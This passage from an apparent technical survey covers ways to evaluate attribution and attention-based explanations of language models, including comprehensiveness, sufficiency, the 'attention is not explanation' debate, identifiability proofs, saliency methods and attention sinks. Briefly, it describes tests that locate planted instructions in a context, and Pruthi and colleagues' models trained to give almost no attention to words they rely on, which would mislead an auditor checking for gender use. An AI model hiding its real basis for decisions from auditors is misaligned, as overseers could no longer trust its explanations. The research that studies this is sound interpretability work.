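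Each measure favours methods that resemble it. Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, with AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, AttriBoT's average top-1 drop was 92.2, about twice ContextCite's 45.2. On the LDS, ContextCite was slightly ahead, 0.87 to 0.85, so a paper that reports only one measure can make either method look better, depending on which measure it reports.

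### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each correct answer. They also proposed two removal measures for classifiers. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class *j* for the text *x*, and *r* is the part of the text that an explanation selects, then

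$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the selected words are removed from the text. A high value is good because it suggests that the selection includes everything the prediction needs. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words are kept, so despite the name, a low value is good, as it suggests that those words are enough for the prediction. If the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.30 without the selected words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05. Either can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the selected words were removed.

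These measures are differences between probabilities, so they are less sensitive than the top-*k* drop to changes in small probabilities. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 is a log-probability drop of 2.30 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.018. When each token has its own score, DeYoung and colleagues compute the measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

On film reviews, attention weights from recurrent classifiers had a comprehensiveness of 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores and 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, while LIME scored 0.212. Yet attention agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, so it did better on plausibility than on faithfulness. LIME's lead on comprehensiveness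 is unsurprising because both LIME and the test use altered inputs.

### Precision and recall

Sometimes the experimenter knows which inputs are responsible, usually because of having planted them. If *F* is the set of inputs that a method flags and *G* is the set of responsible ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are responsible for the answer, and recall is the fraction of responsible inputs that are flagged. Neither depends on the size of each input's effect. A method that always flags five texts can have a precision of at most 0.2 when there is only one planted instruction, so the number of flagged texts matters when comparing papers. In the tests of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time. Such tests need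 a check that the instruction changed the answer, since an instruction that the model ignored should get a low score.

With human markings as *G*, the same formulas measure plausibility, but the scores also depend on how thorough the annotators were. If an annotator stops at the first convincing sentence and leaves a second one unmarked, an explanation that selects the second loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive markings for parts of several datasets because the original annotators had not always marked all the evidence.

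### Three ways to remove an input

The most direct way to remove a word or passage is to delete its tokens, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do in *ContextCite*. This shortens the text, moves later tokens to earlier positions, and puts words side by side that were previously apart. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the measured effect reflects the changed meaning as well as the missing word.

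Replacing an input with a placeholder, such as the mask token used to train BERT or a vector of zeros, keeps the other tokens in their positions. The result depends on how the model processes the placeholder, and many models that generate text were never trained with one.

The third option is to block attention to the input. Its tokens stay in the sequence, but a mask hides them from the other positions, just as the causal mask hides later tokens. Masking only the answer's rows is not enough, because other tokens after the input may already contain information from it, picked up in lower layers. In their work on learned head coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues mask the removed tokens in every head of every layer.

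The method used to remove words can affect the results considerably. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when words were replaced with zero vectors than with mask tokens. With RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower when words were deleted than when attention to them was blocked. Zero vectors and mask tokens both hide a word completely, so the gap between them must come from how the model processes the replacement. The paper recommends mask tokens or blocked attention for models without special training. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention. This avoids relying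 on any one method, but the average doesn't show where their results differ.

### When two passages contain the same answer

Removing inputs one at a time fails when the context is redundant. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer to a question:

| Passages kept | Probability of the answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| A only | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| B only | 0.9 | −0.11 |
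| Neither | 0.1 | −2.30 |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other passage is still there, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, the same as a passage about something else. But removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.20 (the logarithm of 0.9/0.1), which makes the answer one-ninth as likely.

The top-1 drop is 0 here for every method that ranks A or B first. The top-2 drop is 2.20 if both passages are in the top two and 0 if only one is, so the drop can only reveal a good ranking from *k* = 2 onwards. If an explanation selects A alone, its sufficiency is 0, which is perfect, and its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst possible score for a passage that helps. If it selects both, its comprehensiveness rises to 0.8.

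Removing passages at random does detect the effect. If each passage is kept with probability 1/2, A and B are both missing in a quarter of the runs. Adding A raises the log-probability by 2.20 when B is missing and by 0 when B is present, which averages to 1.10. The same is true of B, so each passage is assigned half of the joint effect. These scores rank both passages above irrelevant ones, but they wrongly predict that removing A alone lowers the log-probability by 1.10. Over the four rows of the table, equal scores give an LDS of 0.82, and no additive scores can do better. Testing every pair would find the redundancy directly, but 50 passages have 1,225 pairs, and a fact that occurs three times would require testing triples.

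If two passages each have a leave-one-out score of zero, removing either one alone does not change the model's prediction, but removing both might.

Attention weights may fail a single-removal test even when they correctly reflect where the information came from in the original run. The model might take the answer entirely from A, with a large weight on A and almost none on B, but use B when A is removed. Removing A might then leave the prediction unchanged despite its large weight. An experimenter can test for this by erasing A's content while holding the attention weights at their original values, so that the model cannot switch to B.

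### Altered inputs may be unlike anything in training

If a model was trained only on complete texts, removing words may change its output because the input is unusual, not because those words mattered. This objection is serious for tests that remove single words, and especially for those that remove the top-ranked half of a document's tokens. It is weaker for tests that remove whole documents, since a prompt with nine retrieved documents instead of ten is still an ordinary prompt.

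Comparing each method with random removals of the same size partly controls for the strangeness of the gaps, since random gaps look strange too. The control is only partial because some methods select scattered words and others select whole phrases, and these leave different kinds of gaps.

A more thorough solution is to add inputs with missing tokens to the classifier's training, so that such inputs are no longer out of distribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* recommends this approach, called counterfactual training. It removes almost all the differences between removal methods, although blocking attention still beats using zero vectors by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens are missing. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

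Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train their model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts in which a varying share of the tokens is hidden, from none to all. The model therefore learns that a hidden token means there is no information at that position. The researchers report average benchmark results within about 10% of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Training hides tokens at random and will rarely hide exactly the most important words, so a text with those words removed may still be somewhat unfamiliar to the model, but much less so than to a model that has never seen hidden tokens. This approach does not help with the many models that already exist.

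### Scores can improve because more text remains

Another way to soften the problem is to erase tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Zhao and Shan proposed such a test in 2024. Each token has a score between 0 and 1 and keeps its vector with that probability. Otherwise, zeros replace the vector. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved:

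$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

$\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is the change when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is the change when they tend to be removed, and $\Delta_0$ is the change when all tokens are zero. Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency, and Soft-NC is a version of comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

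*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a flaw in this test. The expected number of surviving tokens equals the sum of the scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, and the output changes less. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, attention weights from the last layer kept 17, and several gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores got a better Soft-NS (0.132) than attention (0.052) or those gradient methods (at most 0.089).

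Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that the average becomes a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, squaring the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.3 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and summarised each curve by the area under it. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets.

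With the correction, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency for both models, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 on one and 0.461 against 0.365 on the other. On comprehensiveness, it did about as well as random scores, with 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, had the best comprehensiveness on both models (0.919 and 0.520). But the researchers chose its number of layers separately for each dataset and model using results on the same measures, an advantage that last-layer attention didn't have.

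Attention did better in other tests in the same paper. When Huang and Chan removed tokens in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and measured how readily the classification flipped, attention had the best average of all methods on Mistral (0.302, against 0.238 for random scores). On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it had the best corrected sufficiency and the second-best corrected comprehensiveness. Last-layer attention seems to put tokens in a useful order, but the sizes of its weights seem poorly calibrated, at least in the smaller models. But several methods consistently beat attention when Huang and Chan held attention at its original values and erased only the content of the tokens. They take this as a sign that some highly weighted words have little effect on the output.

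The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the altered inputs more natural. It still uses zero vectors, which did worse than mask tokens in the BERT experiment above, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from real text.

### The model may already know what the context says

The context can also repeat what the model already knows, as in the earlier pandas example. The model's knowledge then has the same role as passage B, but it can't be deleted from the prompt. Trinh and colleagues designed an experiment around this problem. They gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity a context of six segments. Three came from texts on which they then fine-tuned the model, and three from texts they kept out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o picked relevant segments and edited them into one smooth document, and the researchers recorded where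 each segment came from.

They applied four attribution methods (none of them a sum of attention weights) to three models, before and after fine-tuning. For the original models, they measured accuracy instead of the probability of a particular wording:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top-}k}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

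Utility and removal impact are both expressed as fractions of the accuracy that the model gains from having the full context. With Qwen3-32B, the top three segments chosen by TracLLM, a method for long contexts, had a utility of 1.00 and a removal impact of 0.44. These segments alone recovered the whole gain, but removing them lost less than half of it, presumably because the other three segments contained much of the same information.

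After fine-tuning, the rankings changed considerably. Their agreement with the earlier rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical and the top ranks count most. Trinh and colleagues also converted the scores into guesses about whether each segment came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when context and knowledge overlap. If influence means the effect of removal, the changed rankings alone don't establish unfaithfulness, since the fine-tuned model is a different model and may well depend on its context differently. The failure to identify sources is more informative, but the scores may still be correct, because this part of the study used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context. The model may not need any of the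 segments to answer such a question, including those it has never seen, so all six scores can be low.

Running the model once without any context is a simple precaution before discarding low-scoring passages. If the answer stays about as probable, a low score is not evidence that a passage is irrelevant.

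## The dispute over whether attention explains predictions

Language researchers commonly used attention heatmaps for several years before anyone systematically tested whether the highlighted words were responsible for the predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran such tests on text models and concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations. Replies and further tests followed within months.

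Jain and Wallace's argument has two premises. The agreement premise is that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words roughly as other measures of importance do. The uniqueness premise is that very different weights should lead to a different prediction, because otherwise a heatmap of those weights would explain the original prediction equally well. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently meet either condition. The two premises are independent, and most later papers address only one.

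The models in this dispute are much simpler than a Transformer. A recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and carries a running summary along, goes through the text in both directions and produces one vector $h_j$ for each position. This part of the model is the encoder. A single attention stage then gives each position one weight $\alpha_j$, and a linear layer with parameters $\theta$ turns the weighted sum into a score:

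$$z = \theta \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j, \qquad u_j = \theta \cdot h_j$$

For a task with two classes, *z* is a single number that the model converts into a probability. The number $u_j$, here called the position score, is the value *z* would have if position *j* had all the weight.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients (the output's sensitivity to tiny changes in a word) and with leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained models whose encoder processes each word separately, so $h_j$ contains information only about word *j*.

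| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Hospital records (diabetes or not) | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| bAbI, task 2 (questions needing two facts) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

The ranges cover the two classes. A τ of 0.44 means that two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.07 means about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On average, the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores was 0.2 to 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and either of them.

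Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs of unimportant words. An average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words and therefore 15,931 pairs, and at least one of the five most important words appears in only 880 of them. Two rankings could agree on those five words and still have a τ near zero. But this also applies to the models that don't mix words, and they reached at least 0.67 on both IMDB and 20 Newsgroups, so disorder among unimportant words can't explain the whole difference.

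Some of the high agreement in those models follows from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in a model that does not mix information between positions, a word can affect the output only through its own term $\alpha_j h_j$, and its gradient is $\alpha_j$ times a factor that depends on the word. In a recurrent model, a word also changes the vectors at other positions, and the attention weights at those positions scale that part of its effect. The word "waste" in a film review can therefore matter a great deal even if its own position has little weight, provided that the encoder has carried information about it into neighboring vectors.

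The premise that explanation methods should agree is open to question. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods on a recurrent model and on DistilBERT. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it concludes that agreement between methods should not be a criterion unless there is a proper ground truth. Jain and Wallace had already warned that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective. Leave-one-out also misses redundant evidence, and a post about hockey probably contains plenty of it. A low τ therefore shows that two measures can't both rank influence well, but not which of them is wrong.

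### Different weights, same prediction

To test the uniqueness premise, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the encoder's vectors fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one position originally had a large weight.

In another experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights for each text that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that have no position in common. Many texts had alternatives close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted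 "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these patients' records indicated the diagnosis, so taking weight off those words changed the prediction.

Alternative weights can exist because different weighted sums can have the same result. Suppose three positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then give the same output:

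$$0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1) = (0.5,\ 0.5) = 1\,(0.5,0.5)$$

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but the weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) also give (0.5, 0.5). The third position ranks last under the first set of weights and first under the second. A two-class model allows even more freedom to change the weights, because each position's score is a single number, and weight can be shifted among any three such scores without changing their weighted average.

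Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general version for Transformer heads. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let *a* be one row of weights over *n* positions, and let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the positions' value vectors after the head's part of the output matrix. Adding a change *δ* to the weights leaves the output the same and keeps the sum at 1 if

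$$\delta\, T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

In the example, *δ* can be any multiple of (−1, −1, 2). If the value vectors have *d* entries, these conditions amount to at most *d* + 1 independent equations for *n* unknowns, so the weights can change in at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent directions. All softmax weights are positive, and they stay positive after a small enough step in any of these directions. A head therefore has infinitely many equivalent rows of weights whenever *n* is larger than *d* + 1. (The example has them with only three positions and *d* = 2 because its third vector lies halfway between the other two.) In BERT, *d* is 64, so 66 tokens are enough, and a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent directions. With value vectors of 128 entries and a context of 8,192 tokens, there are at least 8,063.

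The proof guarantees different weights, but they may still rank the positions in the same order. The size of the step depends on the weights that *δ* lowers, and Brunner and colleagues note that there may be little room for change if one position has nearly all the weight. The proof also doesn't show that the head could have produced the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises it for ignoring how the head computes its weights, and finds that identifiability depends strongly on the size of the key vectors. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers can vary the scores in at most 64 directions, so the head can't produce most conceivable rows of weights over a long text.

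Brunner and colleagues proposed a remedy called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The result is unique, but it does not measure influence. When the head's actual weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the third position adds nothing to the output, yet its effective weight is as large as the others'. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as the texts became longer. Raw attention peaked on separator tokens in the middle layers, but effective attention did not.

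Effective weights can also be negative, which makes them harder to read as shares. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, use a similar projection that also keeps the sum at 1. Its weights can be negative too, although they claim to prove otherwise. For example, if four positions have the single numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as their values, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives about 0.68, 0.39, 0.11 and −0.18. Their broader reply to the uniqueness objection doesn't depend on this claim. In their experiments, different weights that gave the same prediction had the same projection, and replacing one projection with another changed the prediction. But like effective attention, the projection gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the three-position example, so it has the same weakness as a measure of influence.

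The original weights aren't false just because other weights would give the same prediction. If a head used the weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), most of its output came from the first two positions, even though (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) would have led to the same result. Requiring a unique explanation is too strict, since two passages can contain the same answer. The shuffling experiment is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than the search for alternative weights, because it doesn't depend on carefully chosen weights. If randomly reassigning the weights hardly changes a prediction, the positions are nearly interchangeable, and their original weights can't explain much.

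### "An explanation", or "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the experiments on agreement convincing but criticized the uniqueness premise. They argued that attention provides one possible explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute it. They also objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained alternative weights. Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a single model could produce all those alternatives.

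Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights and retrains the model, to see whether the task needs attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and on a set of news articles from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention can't be expected to explain a model that doesn't need it. Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, so those correlations are weak evidence about models that depend on attention.

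Another test trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences (SST). For patients without diabetes, they varied considerably between models, so the divergent alternatives that Jain and Wallace found are less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and fixed them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, the simpler model should do well. In the fourth test, they trained an adversary, a complete recurrent model, to match the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then used the adversary's weights in the simpler model too. The table gives the F1 scores.

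| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
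| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were better for the word-by-word model than the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. (Wiegreffe and Pinter trace the exception, anaemia, partly to records in which a handful of words give the answer away.)

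But the adversaries are also evidence for Jain and Wallace's view. On IMDB, one of them had an F1 score of 0.905 and changed the predictions by only 0.022 on average, while its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such models exist, although the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can change. The word-by-word test doesn't settle the dispute either, because weights score well on it when they fall on words that are informative in isolation. An adversary's encoder may have moved the information to other positions. Its weights could then correctly show which positions it uses and still be useless to a model without that encoder. The test supports the more limited claim that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words.

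*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2019) showed that models, including BERT, can keep their accuracy while giving almost no attention to words they demonstrably rely on. This supports Jain and Wallace's conclusion without needing either of their premises. The objection about weights set by hand doesn't apply, because these models compute the weights themselves. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives almost no attention to "she" or "he" therefore can't conclude that the model ignores gender.

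Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, but researchers then need to test plausibility with people. If the explanation has to be faithful, the adversarial models are a reason for caution, because they make similar predictions with different attention weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites the slogan "attention is not not explanation" to defend using attention scores over the sentences of a legal case. It also checks how the predictions change when the highest-scoring sentences are removed, which is a better defence because it tests the sentences' influence directly.

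### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a less demanding standard than Jain and Wallace did. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention stage by their effect on the decision. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, with attention over either sentences or words.

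For the simple score *z* from the start of this section, the effect of removing position *t* in this way has an exact formula. The remaining positions contribute $z - \alpha_t u_t$, and rescaling divides this by $1 - \alpha_t$, so

$$z - z_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(u_t - z)$$

The effect grows with the weight, but it also depends on how far the position score is from *z*, the weighted average of all the position scores. If the rest of the text points the same way, $u_t$ is close to *z* and removing the position changes little, however large its weight. Here is an example with three words and *z* = −0.1:

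| Word | Weight | Position score | Weight × score | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

Word A has the most weight, but removing it has the smallest effect. A's position score is zero, so removing it matters only because its weight shifts to B and C.

Serrano and Smith's results are consistent with this. In models with attention over sentences, removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near-ties. But in at least 84% of the texts, removing the highest-weighted sentence didn't change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over the document, so any of several sentences would be enough to recognise, for example, a question about sport.

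They then removed positions one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often did better. For *z*, this gradient is $u_t$, the factor that attention leaves out. In all 16 models with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often needed slightly fewer removals still.

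The encoder made a large difference. In models with attention over words, decisions changed much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its near neighbours than when a recurrent network mixed the whole text. With no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient ranking, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is only a noisy indicator of importance. Their work supports the negative result on agreement by measuring influence directly, so it avoids the objection that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth. It also doesn't depend on the uniqueness premise.

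### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose in the first place. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find the input words that matter most for a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods exist for exactly this. One of them, gradient × input, multiplies each entry of a word's vector $x_j$ by the gradient of the output *f* with respect to that entry and adds up the products:

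$$s_j = x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f$$

The gradient measures only sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input estimates how much the word actually present contributed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, because the gradient can be close to zero at the real input even when the word matters. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out.

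Saliency methods generally account for the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use gradients directly. Their argument accepts the agreement premise in practice, with saliency as the standard, and makes the uniqueness premise irrelevant.

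They limit their claim by acknowledging that attention may suit other users and goals, and they cite a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. They also concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, that erasing words creates unnatural inputs, and that a list of word scores can't fully explain a nonlinear model. These concessions weaken their statement that, for the developer's goal, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". A method designed to measure influence may still measure it poorly. In Huang and Chan's tests, described in the previous section, last-layer attention beat gradient-based methods on some measures.

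Lopardo and colleagues put the comparison on a mathematical footing by deriving what each method computes for their one-layer classifier. For a single head with output *f*, the gradient with respect to the vector of token *t* is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{u_t - f}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_k^\top q \right], \qquad u_t = W_\ell v_t$$

$W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer, *q* is the summary token's query and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The first term in the brackets describes how a change in the token alters its value vector. The second describes how the change alters its key and therefore how attention is divided, and it contains the same difference between a position score and the output as the removal formula. The attention weight multiplies both terms, which explains why attention and gradients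 correlate in such a model. The bracketed expression can make entries of the gradient negative, and it depends on the final layer, which a heatmap of attention weights does not show.

For the scores from LIME, they derived an approximation for long texts in which every word occurs once:

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha'_t u'_t\right)$$

Here $\alpha'_t$ and $u'_t$ are the weight and position score of the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a removed word. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the three words in the table above get LIME scores of 0, −0.45 and 0.30. Word A drops from first place to last, and B and C get opposite signs. A weakness of LIME is that its scores depend on the choice of placeholder, because the formula gives a word a score near zero whenever it contributes about as much as the placeholder.

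Lopardo and colleagues agree with Bastings and Filippova. Their formulas explain the disagreement between attention and the other methods, which Jain and Wallace could only observe. The formulas don't show that gradients or LIME are faithful, but they identify information that the output depends on and that is missing from the attention weights, at least in a model with one layer, no residual connections and a linear output.

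### What carries over to Transformers

The 2019 correlations describe recurrent models with one attention stage, so they don't carry over to Transformers. A Transformer that classifies the same film reviews could have a higher or lower τ, depending on which heads and layers go into the score. The shuffling results depend just as much on the model. Equal weights do little harm in a recurrent classifier because the encoder has already spread information across the text before the attention stage, whereas in a Transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions.

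The task also matters. Bastings and Filippova note that findings from text classification may not hold where attention is essential, as in translation. In a recurrent English-to-German translator trained by Pruthi and colleagues, equal weights lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 18.5. Yet even a Transformer doesn't always need informative weights in every layer. In work by Wen and colleagues, cited by Lopardo and colleagues, models that learn to match brackets can have a nearly random attention pattern in a single layer and still be highly accurate.

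Changing attention weights is also a less clean experiment in a deep model. With a single attention stage, an experimenter can change the weights and leave everything before them alone. In a Transformer, new weights in layer 3 change the vectors that enter layer 4, and so change the queries, keys and attention weights there. Researchers can freeze the later weights at their original values, but a frozen run leaves out the effects that pass through those weights, while a normal run includes them, so papers need to state which one they used. Bastings and Filippova report a stricter objection by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, who argue that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can intervene on it while keeping all other variables the same. This is too strong as a general rule, since freezing keeps the later weights the same.

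The problem of mixing carries over to Transformers and becomes worse. Serrano and Smith found that attention became a poorer guide to predictions as the encoder mixed more of the text, and every layer of a Transformer mixes the positions again. Brunner and colleagues' proof applies directly to Transformers, and the longer the context, the more the attention weights can vary without changing the output. Pruthi and colleagues' finding that a model can rely on words that get almost no attention also applies, since BERT was one of the models they tested.

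*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar gap between attention and behaviour in a language model that sometimes used a word the prompt had forbidden. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The weights therefore didn't show whether the instruction would work. However, averaging over all heads and layers can hide a few heads that behave differently. The learned head coefficients of Cohen-Wang and colleagues also do predict the effects of removal well in some language models.

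## Why a high attention weight can carry little information

In most language models, the first position gets the most attention, and it usually holds a start marker with no content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in one layer. A plain sum over such a model's attention tensor will usually rank this attention sink first, as it did the start token in the worked example.

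An attention head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a position whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, however large the weight. This is roughly what happens at attention sinks.

### Heads with nothing to fetch

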